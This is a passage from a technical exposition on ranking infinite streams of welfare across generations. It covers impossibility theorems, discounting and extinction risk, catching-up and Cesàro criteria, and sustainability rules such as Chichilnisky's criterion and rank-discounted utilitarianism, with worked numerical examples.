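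x = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
y = 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The streams x and y differ only for the first generation, which has 1 in x and 0 in y. If the first generation in y shares equally with n generations that have 1, each ends up with n/(n + 1). This takes only Pigou–Dalton transfers, so the result is better than y, and it improves as more generations share. As n grows, everyone who shares gets closer to 1, and the stream approaches x. By continuity, x is better than y.

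Now suppose the first generation in x shares its 1 equally with n generations that have 0, so that each has 1/(n + 1). Again every step is an improvement, and as n grows the stream approaches y. So y is better than x as well, which is impossible. An endless supply of generations makes it possible to remove a whole unit of welfare by dividing it into amounts too small to affect a continuous ranking, or to add one in the same way.

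Dropping continuity and requiring only a social welfare function helps very little. In *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, José Alcantud finds a nearly universal conflict between social welfare functions and strict preferences for reducing inequality. Dubey and Laguzzi collect results of this kind by Alcantud, María García-Sanz and Sakamoto.

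| Welfare levels | Concern for the worse off | Efficiency | Is there a social welfare function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real numbers | Pigou–Dalton | Weak Pareto | No (Alcantud, 2012) |
| 0 to 1 | Strong equity | Monotonicity | No (Alcantud, 2013) |
| Any four or more levels | Hammond equity | Strong Pareto | No (Alcantud and García-Sanz, 2013) |
| 0 to 1 | Pigou–Dalton and finite anonymity | Weak dominance | Yes (Alcantud, 2010; Sakamoto, 2012) |

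Hammond equity needs at least four levels to apply, since it involves two different levels before the change and two others between them. The positive result in the last row depends on a much weaker efficiency axiom, weak dominance. This axiom makes a stream better if a single generation gains and everyone else stays the same, but the function need not increase when infinitely many generations gain at once. Sakamoto also proved impossibility results for variants of strong equity.

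An endless future is not to blame for all of this. The conflict between strong equity and monotonicity already arises with three generations. For each number a between 0 and 0.3, let

p(a) = (a, 0.3, 0.9) and q(a) = (a, 0.4, 0.6).

By strong equity q(a) is better than p(a), because the second generation gains at the expense of the better-off third. If b is greater than a but still below 0.3, then p(b) is better than q(a). Two changes turn q(a) into p(b). The first raises the first generation from a to b and lowers the second from 0.4 to 0.3, which is an improvement by strong equity. The second raises the third generation from 0.6 to 0.9, which by monotonicity can't make things worse. Any numerical score would therefore leave a separate gap between p(a) and q(a) for every a, and again there are too few fractions to put one in each gap. So no numerical score can represent the ranking of an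 agent that accepts any loss to the better off for any gain to the worse off, however short its horizon.

The Pigou–Dalton principle, by contrast, is compatible with strong Pareto and anonymity over a finite horizon. The sum of the square roots of everyone's welfare satisfies all three, provided that no one's welfare is negative. The impossibility in the first row of the table therefore depends on the infinite number of generations as well as on the principle. Discounting the square roots doesn't solve the problem, because the discounted sum can violate the principle when a better-off generation gives to a worse-off later one, whose gain may count for less than the earlier generation's loss.

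Complete orders exist if the agent also gives up the score. In 2007 Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura proved that some social welfare orders satisfy finite anonymity, strong Pareto and the Pigou–Dalton principle, and that others satisfy the first two along with strong equity. Their proof is non-constructive, like Svensson's, and the theorems of Zame and Lauwers imply that any such proof must be.

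Dubey and Laguzzi consider a version of strong equity that applies to infinitely many pairs of generations at once. If welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, no ranking satisfies it, not even an incomplete one. The extension seems natural, since taking from the better off to help the worse off should still be an improvement if it happens in every century.

Lauwers reports a proof by Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra that every complete ranking that combines strong Pareto with Hammond equity, or with the Pigou–Dalton principle, is non-constructible, whether or not it treats generations equally in other respects. A designer therefore can't avoid non-constructibility by dropping finite anonymity, as discounting does, while keeping strong Pareto and Hammond equity.

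## Which assumptions of the impossibility theorems an agent can drop

For an agent with a last period, the undiscounted sum and leximin both satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The agent must still decide how much the first generations should give up for later ones, and the two rules can give opposite answers.

### A last period

*Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) discusses Kenneth Arrow's example of an investment that only the first generation can make. Suppose every generation has 100 units of perishable goods, and each unit the first generation invests gives every later generation an extra 0.01 units. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum of welfare chooses as follows.

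| Later generations | First generation keeps | Each later generation gets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 50.2 | 100.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 100.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 100.99 |

With a thousand later generations, the first gives up 90 units so that each of the others gets 0.9 more. A leximin agent never invests, because any investment makes the first generation the worst off.

The size of the sacrifice depends on how quickly welfare levels off as people get richer. With a thousand later generations, the first keeps 32 units if welfare is −1/c, where c is consumption, and 63 if it is −1/c⁴. Chichilnisky and colleagues report a general result by Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz that, under an assumption about technology, any efficient path on which consumption never falls is the best path for some undiscounted sum. Equal weights therefore constrain the division between early and late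 generations less than they appear to, because a designer can get almost any division by choosing the welfare function.

The extreme sacrifice returns if the horizon is long enough. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, quote Asheim's estimate that about 10 million people could live in the future for each person alive now, if the Earth stays habitable for 500 million years and the population holds steady at 10 billion. Nearly 7 million generations of 73 years each would fit in that time. In Arrow's example with logarithmic welfare, the first of them would keep less than 0.002 of its 100 units.

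An agent with a short horizon avoids this by ignoring everyone who lives after that horizon. In the small economy with capital of 100 and a 5% return, a leximin agent planning for fifty generations gives each of them 5.48 units instead of 5, and leaves no capital for the fifty-first. Chichilnisky and colleagues object that the agent will eventually reach any finite horizon, so consistent planning has to allow for an indefinite future.

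### An uncertain end

Their own proposal is to keep the future open-ended but treat its length as uncertain. Suppose that humanity has the same probability h of dying out in each period, whatever anyone does. The agent gives equal weight to every generation that actually lives, so if there turn out to be n generations, the score is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The agent doesn't know n, so it maximises the expected score. Generation t contributes to that score only if humanity survives long enough, which has probability (1 − h)ᵗ. The expected score is therefore

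(1 − h)u₁ + (1 − h)²u₂ + (1 − h)³u₃ + …

This is a discounted sum with a discount factor of 1 − h. If the risk h is 0.1% a year, a life that starts a century from now has a weight of about 0.90. If we instead discounted for delay alone at 2% a year, its weight would be about 0.14.

Chichilnisky and colleagues derive the formula from a version of the veil of ignorance in which the decision-maker has an equal chance of being anyone. With infinitely many people no such lottery exists, because equal positive probabilities add up to infinity and zero probabilities add up to zero. They instead make the chance of being a particular person proportional to the probability that humanity survives to that person's generation. This works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, a population that grew by 0.2% a year forever would violate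 this condition. They also require welfare to stay between fixed limits, since rapid growth in welfare could otherwise make the expected total infinite too.

Formally, the agent still violates finite anonymity. Swapping the welfare levels of generations 1 and 50 changes its score because generation 50 may never exist. In any history that reaches generation 50, the two generations count equally, which seems to preserve most of what people want from equal treatment.

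But it still requires a large sacrifice from the present. In the small economy with logarithmic welfare and an extinction risk of 0.1% per period, the agent gives the first generation 0.105 of the 105 available units of consumption. The 82nd generation is the first to get more than 5 units.

The argument also depends on how the risk changes over time, as these invented cases show for a constant population.

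| Risk of extinction in period t | Chance of surviving for ever | Expected number of generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every period | 0 | 999 |
| 2/(t + 1000), which starts at 0.2% and halves in about 1,000 periods | 0 | 999 |
| 1/(t + 1000), which starts at 0.1% and halves in about 1,000 periods | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1% at first, then 1% lower each period | about 90% | infinite |

In the third case, extinction is certain, but the risk falls so quickly that the expected number of generations is infinite and the original problem returns. In the fourth, the agent also needs a way to score a history that never ends. Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest adding a separate term based on the levels that the stream keeps approaching. This makes the rule one of the sustainability criteria that lie between discounting and the minimum.

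Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that human action has a negligible effect on extinction risk, which is harder to accept for an agent with much influence. If everyone has the same positive welfare, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles the expected total, so it is worth as much as doubling everyone's welfare forever. The zero point then becomes crucial. Chichilnisky and colleagues set the welfare of someone who never exists at zero. If the agent instead set zero at a comfortable level of welfare that most people don't reach, it would count early extinction as a gain.

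A maximin agent can also use extinction risk, by taking the lowest level in each possible history and averaging over histories. The streams 1 + 1/t and 1, 1, 1, … have the same infimum, so plain maximin ranks them equally, although every generation is better off in the first. In a history that stops after generation n, however, the lowest level in the first stream is 1 + 1/n. At an extinction risk of 0.1% per period, its expected minimum is about 1.007, compared with 1 for the constant stream. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the expected minimum rises whenever every generation gains, so the rule satisfies weak Pareto. A gain to a single generation can still leave the expected minimum unchanged, and a bad thousandth generation lowers it only in histories that last that long.

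### Coarse scales of welfare

An agent can also escape some of the theorems by recording welfare on a coarser scale. In the 2011 published version of *On Equitable Social Welfare Functions Satisfying the Weak Pareto Axiom*, Dubey and Mitra proved that a social welfare function with finite anonymity and weak Pareto exists except when some of the possible welfare levels are ordered like the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …), with no lowest or highest.

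The order of the levels matters more than how many there are. A set of levels is acceptable if every selection from it has a lowest or a highest member. Levels that crowd towards the middle, such as 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, … from below and 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, … from above, meet this condition. It fails for levels that crowd towards the ends, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, because they have neither a lowest nor a highest member. The full range from 0 to 1 contains this second set, so it is ruled out too.

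Plain maximin satisfies weak Pareto on any welfare scale with finitely many levels. This includes every number format in a computer, since even a 64-bit number has at most 2⁶⁴ possible values. On such a scale, some generation is always the worst off, and if every generation gains, the lowest level must rise by at least one step.

On other acceptable scales, Dubey and Mitra use a weighted average of the infimum and the supremum. In an October 2026 paper, Dubey and Laguzzi point out that this formula can rank two streams differently once a first period they share is over. For example, the streams 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … and 1/2, 3/4, 4/5, … score the same, since each has an infimum of 1/2 and a supremum of 1. Without the first period, their infima are 2/3 and 3/4, so the second stream scores higher.

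Dubey and Laguzzi construct a function without this fault. It also satisfies almost weak Pareto, under which a stream is better if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. Although this axiom is stronger, they prove that such functions exist on exactly the same scales as before. For welfare in whole numbers from 1 upwards, the agent first counts the generations at level 1, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are equal, it compares the numbers at level 2, and so on. If it reaches a level that infinitely many generations have in both streams, it stops and treats the streams as equal. So 1, 5, 5, 5, … is better than 1, 2, 2, 2, …, although their minimums are the same.

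This is a form of leximin, which has no numerical score when welfare can be any real number. The agent can score streams here because a countable list of benchmarks is enough to separate them. Each benchmark is a finite list of counts, such as "one generation at level 1, three at level 2", followed by infinitely many generations at the next level. The agent adds 1/2 to a stream's score if it is at least as good as the first benchmark, 1/4 if it is at least as good as the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on.

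The rule still ignores many gains. The streams 1, 2, 1, 2, … and 1, 3, 1, 3, … tie because both leave infinitely many generations at level 1. The results that Dubey and Laguzzi collect show that no other function can avoid every failure of this kind. Under the axiom in each row, one stream is better than another if nobody loses and the stated condition holds.

| Who gains | Scales that allow a function with finite anonymity |
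|---|---|
| At least one generation (strong Pareto) | None |
| Infinitely many generations | None |
| A share of generations that approaches 100% | Those with finitely many levels |
| All but finitely many generations (almost weak Pareto) | Those with no levels arranged like all the whole numbers |
| Every generation (weak Pareto) | The same |

Finite precision doesn't avoid the impossibility result for strong Pareto, because Basu and Mitra's proof needs only two welfare levels, zero and one. It does help with the third row. With finitely many levels, every gain is at least one step, so if nearly everyone gains, average welfare over a long enough period rises noticeably. With infinitely many levels, the gains can shrink so fast that their average approaches zero.

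But measuring welfare in steps avoids the impossibility partly by hiding the problem. If an agent rounds welfare to the nearest hundredth, it records the stream 1 + 1/t as exactly 1 from the 201st generation on. Its records no longer show that everyone is better off than in a constant stream of 1, so it can rank the two as equal without violating weak Pareto, even though every generation is still better off by the same amount as before. Whether this matters depends on whether welfare itself comes in steps or only the agent's measurements do.

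For the last three axioms in the table, giving up the score does not make more scales usable in practice. On every scale that rules out a function, each complete ranking with these properties is non-constructible. Dubey and colleagues conclude that policy makers cannot act on proofs that such rankings exist.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

If the agent can leave some pairs of streams unranked, it can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto with a simple explicit rule. Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed such rules in 1965. Under the catching-up criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its running total is never behind. For a strict preference, the overtaking criterion also requires the running total to stay ahead from some date on.

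A swap among finitely many generations has no effect on the running totals once all of them are past, and an extra unit for one generation puts a stream ahead for ever. An agent can use either criterion to compare any two streams whose difference eventually settles. The trouble comes with streams that keep trading the lead, such as

1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

The first is ahead by 1 after every odd period and behind by 1 after every even period, so neither criterion ranks them.

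*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2026) describes a variant that compares totals only at regular intervals, such as every second period. This fixed-step criterion ranks the second stream above the first. It also corrects a slight bias in the catching-up criterion, which ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, … because its total is ahead half the time and never behind. The fixed-step criterion treats these two streams as equally good because their totals are equal at every second period.

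Checking the totals at a fixed interval doesn't help if the lead alternates over longer and longer stretches. Suppose one stream gives 1 to generation 1, generations 4–7, generations 16–31 and so on, and 0 to everyone else, while the other gives 1 only to the generations that get 0 in the first. The first stream is ahead by 1 after generation 1, behind by 1 after generation 3, ahead by 3 after generation 7, behind by 5 after generation 15, and ahead by 11 after generation 31. Whatever the interval, the first stream is ahead at some checks and behind at others.

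An agent that can rank every plan it is considering may still have no best one. Suppose that consumption in the small economy grows by a constant percentage each period, and that welfare is again the logarithm of consumption. A plan that starts at 3 and grows by 2% overtakes one that starts at 4 and grows by 1% once 60 generations have lived. A plan that starts at 2 and grows by 3% eventually overtakes both. Growth of 5% would leave nothing to consume, but for any plan with slower growth there is a better one that grows slightly faster and still stays below 5%.

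Ramsey showed in 1928 that undiscounted planning can have a solution if welfare levels off fast enough as consumption rises. If welfare is −1/c, consumption under the best plan in the small economy starts at about 2.53 and grows by 2.5% a generation. If welfare is −1/c⁴, it starts at about 4.02 and grows by 1%, which is fairly close to the maximin plan's constant 5.

### Ignoring single generations

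To keep a complete ranking and a continuous score, an agent can weaken the Pareto axiom instead. The Cesàro average of a stream is the value that its running average approaches:

limit of (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)/T as T grows.

Nakamura proves that, for bounded streams with such an average, it gives the only social welfare order that satisfies finite anonymity, continuity and the following three conditions.

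- Uniform Pareto: a stream is better if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount.
- One-generation additivity: adding the same amount to one generation's welfare in both streams doesn't change their ranking.
- Mean consistency: take the first T levels of each stream and give everyone later the average of those levels. If the first stream is at least as good after this change for every large enough T, then it is at least as good in its original form.

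Finite anonymity and one-generation additivity make the agent indifferent to transfers. Suppose two streams differ only in their first two generations, which have welfare levels 3 and 1 in one stream and 2 and 2 in the other. Adding 1 to the second generation in both streams gives 3 and 2 in one and 2 and 3 in the other. These are the same levels in a different order, so the new streams are equally good by anonymity, and the original streams are equally good by additivity. So only the total matters over any finite stretch, and mean consistency extends this to the whole stream.

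An agent that wants to protect the worst-off period would reject the Cesàro average's indifference between a steady 5 and alternating between 0 and 10. It could use the infimum, which satisfies every condition except one-generation additivity, or the lim inf, the lowest level that a stream keeps approaching, which satisfies every condition except mean consistency. Averaging the square roots of welfare would also favour the steady 5, but it wouldn't fix the main weakness of the Cesàro average.

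The weakness is that no finite stretch of suffering affects the average. A million generations at 0 followed by 10 forever has the same average as 10 from the start. Even infinitely many generations can suffer without lowering the average, if they are rare enough. If generations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on have 0 and everyone else has 10, only a tenth of the first hundred generations suffer and only a hundredth of the first ten thousand, so the average is still 10. An agent that could end a famine today would get the same average if it waited a million years first.

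The Cesàro average is also the limit of the discounted sum, normalised by 1 − β, as the discount factor β approaches 1. If the first hundred generations have welfare 0 and all later generations have 10, the normalised sum is 3.66 at β = 0.99, 9.05 at 0.999 and 9.90 at 0.9999. The first hundred generations lower the sum at any discount factor below 1, but they have no effect on the limit, which is 10.

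Khan and Stinchcombe defend patient criteria by arguing that infinite models approximate very large finite ones. In their model, the gains that seem to violate Pareto go to a negligible share of the population. This defence is reasonable for a single generation, which might be one of several million, but much weaker for long stretches. If 700,000 out of 7 million generations have 0 and the rest have 10, the average falls to 9, but the infinite model would give no weight to the same 700,000 generations.

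Khan and Stinchcombe also show that patience alone doesn't ensure equal treatment of generations. With a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of one period reduces the weight of welfare by only 0.1%, but over a history of 20,000 periods, the second half has only about 0.005% of the total weight. If the horizon lengthens fast enough as the discount factor approaches 1, discounting over short delays disappears, yet the second half's share of the weight still falls to zero. They therefore require indifference to every reshuffling of generations in the large finite populations that their model approximates.

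Some streams have no Cesàro average. In the stream with ones for generation 1, generations 4–7, generations 16–31 and so on, the running average swings forever between about one-third and two-thirds. Nakamura shows that the agent can still score such streams with an explicit formula, such as the lowest value that the normalised discounted sum keeps approaching as β approaches 1. This formula ranks all bounded streams and never reverses a ranking made by the catching-up criterion. If the designer also requires that adding the same stream to both sides never changes the ranking, Nakamura's existence proof relies on the axiom of choice. Whether it has to is an open question.

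### Ranking almost every pair

These explicit rules can decide little, as a random pair of streams shows. Suppose a fair coin determines whether each generation has 0 or 1 in each stream. The lead in running totals almost surely switches between the streams infinitely often, so the catching-up criterion leaves them unranked. Both streams almost surely have a Cesàro average of one-half, so the Cesàro criterion treats them as equal. The problem is less serious in practice because real policies differ more systematically than coin tosses do.

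The axioms do not imply such indecision, since a modified version of Svensson's order ranks almost all pairs strictly. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) construct it by grouping streams that are finite rearrangements of one another, because anonymity requires them to tie. One group ranks above another if some stream in the first is at least as good for every generation as some stream in the second. Svensson's method of completing such a partial ranking may add ties, but Greinecker and Nielsen's method places every group strictly above or below every other.

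The only remaining ties are within groups. Any given stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, so a random second stream has probability zero of being one of them. The proof works for almost any set of welfare levels, including a finite one, so coarse measurement doesn't force the agent to accept more ties. But the proof relies on the axiom of choice, and the resulting ranking, like Svensson's, can't be written down.

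## Sustainability criteria between discounting and the minimum

An agent only has to choose among the streams that its economy can produce, not rank every pair of conceivable streams. For that choice, finite anonymity and strong Pareto are more useful than one might expect from the impossibility theorems. In most growth models, these two axioms rule out any plan under which later generations cannot live as well as earlier ones.

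### Which paths are sustainable

Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden (1999), in *Justifying Sustainability*, say that a generation behaves sustainably if it leaves enough capital for every later generation to have at least as much welfare. Capital here includes forests and oil deposits as well as machines. A path is sustainable if every generation along it behaves sustainably.

In the small economy, a generation that inherits capital of k and consumes c leaves 1.05k − c. Its successors can consume 5% of that amount for ever, so its behaviour is sustainable if

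c ≤ 0.05(1.05k − c), which simplifies to c ≤ 0.05k.

With capital of 100 the limit is 5, and a generation that keeps within the limit never reduces the capital stock.

If welfare never falls along a path, the path is sustainable, because each generation's successors live at least as well. But welfare can also fall along a sustainable path. On the path 5, 3, 5.1, 5.1, …, the first generation leaves the second enough to have 5, and the second is worse off only because it saves more than it needs to. A sustainable path can also be wasteful, as when everyone consumes 4 and the capital piles up unused.

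### The argument from equal treatment and efficiency

Suppose an agent plans to give 6 to the first generation, 4 to the second, and a constant amount to each later generation. It can give each of them at most 4.9975. If it instead gives 4 to the first generation and 6 to the second, it invests two units for one more period and earns 0.1 on them. Each later generation can then have 5.0025.

Finite anonymity implies that (6, 4, 4.9975, 4.9975, …) and (4, 6, 4.9975, 4.9975, …) are equally good. Strong Pareto implies that (4, 6, 5.0025, 5.0025, …) is better than (4, 6, 4.9975, 4.9975, …), so it is also better than (6, 4, 4.9975, 4.9975, …). The agent can make the same kind of swap wherever welfare drops from one period to the next, so a plan with a drop is never the best available.

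Asheim and colleagues call the property behind this argument immediate productivity. It requires that if one generation is better off than the next, the agent can always swap their welfare levels and have something left over. They prove that the surviving plans are then exactly the efficient ones on which welfare never falls. To see why nothing beats such a plan, suppose that another plan did once its first T levels were rearranged. By repeated swaps, the agent could also carry out that other plan with its first T levels sorted from lowest to highest. The sorted version would leave nobody worse off than the efficient plan does and somebody better off, which contradicts the plan's efficiency.

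The argument doesn't require a numerical score or a complete ranking, so the theorems of Basu and Mitra, Zame, and Lauwers don't rule it out. It uses only the Suppes–Sen grading principle, which consists of the comparisons that follow from the two axioms alone. It also compares generations only by their levels of welfare, so its conclusion follows from both leximin and undiscounted utilitarianism, though they differ on much else.

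In the resource economies that Solow studied, an agent that maximises a discounted sum lets consumption fall towards zero. These economies have immediate productivity as long as more capital means more output, so the two axioms rule out the discounted plan at every discount factor. The axioms also rule out some sustainable paths. For example, the agent can improve on 5, 3, 5.1, 5.1, … by giving the first generation 3 and the second 5, which leaves 5.105 for every later generation.

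Immediate productivity fails if stored goods lose value. If two units of grain shrink to 1.9 over the winter, postponing consumption leaves the agent with less to consume, and falling consumption may be the best it can achieve. Asheim and colleagues also assume that later generations are certain to exist. If each period carried a 6% risk of extinction, postponing consumption at a 5% return would reduce expected consumption.

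There may also be no surviving plan. Suppose the return on capital is 100% in the first period, 50% in the second, 33% in the third and so on. The return is always positive, but it shrinks so fast that no positive level of consumption can last forever. Every plan can then be improved. To exclude such cases, Asheim and colleagues assume that from any starting stock, some constant path is efficient.

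In the small economy, the two axioms leave too many possible plans. They allow constant consumption of 5, but also the plan that starts at 0.105 and grows by 4.9% a generation, which was the best plan under an extinction risk of 0.1%. The axioms protect later generations from earlier ones but do not limit how much earlier generations must give up. An agent needs a more specific criterion to choose among the remaining plans.

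### A separate weight for the far future

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, proposed that a ranking of welfare streams should be neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future. A ranking is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it places one stream above another, there is some date after which no change in welfare could alter that order. It is a dictatorship of the future if no change in the welfare of any finite number of generations could alter it.

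*What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky 1997) proves that the discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present. Suppose that welfare is always between 0 and 1, the discount factor β is 0.9, and one stream is ahead of another by 0.01 on the normalised sum. No change to welfare after period 51 can reverse their ranking, even if welfare from then on is 0 in the leading stream and 1 in the other. At β = 0.999 there is still such a cutoff, at period 5,296. The lim inf and the long-run average are dictatorships of the future. Chichilnisky also rejects the infimum, because it ignores gains above the lowest level.

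Her solution is to add the two kinds of dictatorship together. In its simplest form, the score is

(1 − γ) × (1 − β)(u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + …) + γ × (the level that uₜ approaches),

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion has the same form, with the infimum in place of the long-run level. Chichilnisky proves that any score that is continuous and additive and satisfies her axioms must have these two parts, though the weights in the first part needn't shrink at a constant rate. For streams that never settle down, she extends the second part with a theorem that guarantees an extension without supplying a formula. A designer who wants a formula can use the lim inf, at the cost of additivity.

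The criterion satisfies strong Pareto, because every generation has some weight in the discounted sum. It violates finite anonymity for the same reason that discounting does. More troubling, it gives very little weight to anyone between the near future and the infinitely distant future. Suppose a catastrophe lasts from period 101 to period 1,000,000 and is followed by full recovery. The long-run term doesn't change, and at β = 0.9 the discounted part can fall by at most 0.003% of the range of welfare.

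The criterion often has no best plan. In the small economy with logarithmic welfare and β = 0.9, the discounted part is highest under a plan that starts with consumption of 10.5 and reduces it by 5.5% a period. After 100 periods, capital has fallen to about 0.35. The 101st generation can still rebuild by consuming 0.014 and letting consumption grow by 1% a period. Consumption then passes 5 about 590 periods later and eventually exceeds any level, so the long-run term is as high as it could be. If the agent waits until period 200 to start rebuilding, the long-run term is the same and the discounted part is higher. Waiting until period 300 is better still. But if the agent never starts, consumption approaches zero and the long-run term collapses. The agent can therefore always do better by postponing the recovery further, provided that it eventually starts.

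Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding extinction*, describes her criterion as equivalent to maximising discounted utility subject to a constraint on long-run survival. This description makes the criterion's purpose clearer, but a constraint on the distant future alone leads to the same postponement in the small economy. The agent can satisfy the constraint from any positive stock of capital, so it has no reason to start soon. The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion avoids this problem because its floor applies to every period.

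Chichilnisky's own remedy is a discount rate that falls towards zero. For a resource such as a forest, which people value both for what they harvest and for its own sake, an optimum exists exactly when the discount rate approaches zero. That optimum leads to what she calls the "green golden rule", the combination of harvest and stock that gives the highest welfare that can last for ever.

Suppose a forest has a full stock of 100 and grows by 0.1s(1 − s/100) a year when the stock is s, and welfare is the logarithm of the harvest plus the logarithm of the stock. An agent with a constant discount rate of 5% ends up with a stock of 50 and a harvest of 2.5 a year. Under the green golden rule, the stock is about 67 and the harvest about 2.2. People harvest slightly less each year, but they have a third more forest and higher welfare.

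Chichilnisky cites early experiments on how people value future benefits as support for a falling discount rate. Their choices implied rates of 15% or more over periods of up to five years, about 10% over ten, 5% over thirty to fifty, and 2% over a century. If the weight on year t is 1/t², the discount rate is 2/t, which is 5% at forty years and 2% at a hundred. She calls the experimental evidence tentative, and it describes how people choose rather than how they should choose.

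Asheim and colleagues raise the stronger objection that a falling discount rate makes the long-run term redundant, even though this term is what distinguishes the criterion from discounting. If the rate approaches zero, the discounted sum alone leads the agent to the green golden rule. When the rate is constant, the long-run term prevents the agent from finding a best plan. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) points out that even where an optimum exists, successive decision-makers won't agree on it.

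### Counting the present only when it is worse off

Discounting does most damage when the present is better off than the future, because the agent then gives extra weight to the generation that needs it least. Asheim and Mitra (2009), in *Sustainability and Discounted Utilitarianism in Models of Economic Growth*, remove this weight. Their rule, sustainable discounted utilitarianism, gives a stream the score

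W(u₁, u₂, u₃, …) = min{(1 − β)u₁ + βW(u₂, u₃, …), W(u₂, u₃, …)}.

The first expression in the braces is the present plus the discounted future, and the second is the future alone. If the present is worse off than the future (as scored by W), the first expression is smaller, and the rule works like ordinary discounting. If the present is better off, the second is smaller, and the present doesn't count.

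The agent calculates the score backwards. Suppose the stream is 4, 8, 2, 5, 5, 5, … and β = 0.9. From period 4 on, the score is 5. In period 3 welfare is 2, which is less than 5, so the score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. In period 2 welfare is 8, which is more than 4.7, so the score stays at 4.7, as it would if welfare in that period were 800. In period 1 welfare is 4, which is less than 4.7, so the score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 4.7 = 4.63. If a stream never settles at a constant level, the agent starts from the discounted sum at some distant date, works backwards, and takes the limit as that date moves further into the future.

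The moral idea behind the rule is an axiom called Hammond equity for the future. Suppose the first generation makes a sacrifice that raises the welfare of all later generations equally, and it remains better off than they are. Under the axiom, the resulting stream is at least as good as the original. For example, (6, 3.1, 3.1, …) must be at least as good as (10, 3, 3, …). The discounted sum violates the axiom at β = 0.9, because the first stream scores 3.39 and the second 3.7. Chichilnisky's criterion also violates it if γ is one-half.

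This axiom is weaker than ordinary Hammond equity because it requires infinitely many generations to gain, not just one. In the example, the first generation loses 4, which equals the total gain of forty later generations at 0.1 each. Those forty gains amount to a series of Pigou–Dalton transfers, and every generation after them gains without any further loss to others. As Asheim and Mitra note, both utilitarians and egalitarians can therefore accept the axiom.

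However, even this weak axiom conflicts with strong Pareto when combined with continuity. By Hammond equity for the future, (6, 3 + ε, 3 + ε, …) is at least as good as (10, 3, 3, …), however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, continuity makes (6, 3, 3, …) at least as good as (10, 3, 3, …). The agent must then be indifferent to the first generation's four extra units, even though giving them up would benefit nobody. Any continuous rule that satisfies the axiom has this consequence, whatever its formula.

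Sustainable discounted utilitarianism also violates "independent present", the part of Koopmans's independence axiom that requires the ranking of levels in the first two periods not to depend on what happens later. Suppose an agent with β = 0.9 can give the first two generations either (6, 3) or (4, 5).

| Everyone later has | Score with (6, 3) first | Score with (4, 5) first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.97 | 8.95 |
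| 4 | 3.9 | 4 |

If every later generation has 10, the first two generations are the poorest under either option, and the agent slightly favours the earlier one, as any discounting agent would. If every later generation has 4, the agent chooses (4, 5) over (6, 3), because (6, 3) would make the first generation the best off of all and the second the worst off.

The objection to "independent present" is that it makes the agent ignore how later generations fare, which affects whether a generation is badly off compared with others. Someone who cares about relative position should therefore reject the axiom, and without it Koopmans's argument no longer leads to the discounted sum. The practical drawback is that the agent has to forecast the distant future before it can settle a conflict between today and tomorrow. The rule does keep "independent future", under which two streams that start with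 the same level are ranked by what follows.

### Discounting by rank

Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Zuber and Asheim proposed, also discounts the better off, but it ignores dates entirely. The agent sorts the generations from worst off to best off and applies the discount factor to their position in that list:

(1 − β)(u₍₁₎ + βu₍₂₎ + β²u₍₃₎ + …),

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest level, u₍₂₎ the second-lowest, and so on. Streams that can't be sorted get the same treatment as in Asheim and Zuber's version of leximin, which disregards any welfare above the lim inf.

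The stream 4, 8, 2, 5, 5, 5, … has a lim inf of 5, so the agent lowers the 8 to 5 and sorts the stream into 2, 4, 5, 5, 5, …. At β = 0.9 the score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.61. The next table compares this score with those from the other criteria and adds a second stream in which every generation has 5 except the fiftieth, which has 2.

| Criterion, with β = 0.9 | 4, 8, 2, then 5 for ever | 5 for ever, except 2 in period 50 |
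|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | 4.93 | 4.998 |
| Chichilnisky's criterion (γ = 0.5) | 4.96 | 4.999 |
| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | 4.63 | 4.7 |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | 4.61 | 4.7 |
| Infimum | 2 | 2 |

Under every criterion in the table, a constant stream's score equals its level. An agent choosing between the first stream and a constant 4.65 would choose the first stream under discounted utilitarianism or Chichilnisky's criterion and the constant stream under the other three. If the constant level were 4.5, the agent would choose the constant stream only under maximin.

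Discounting reduces the effect of the late disaster in the second stream almost to nothing, and Chichilnisky's criterion reduces it further, because the long-run level is still 5. Under the sustainable and rank-discounted rules, the disaster lowers the score by 0.3, as much as it would in the first period. These two rules therefore protect a single bad period whenever it comes, provided that other generations are better off, but large enough gains to others can still outweigh it.

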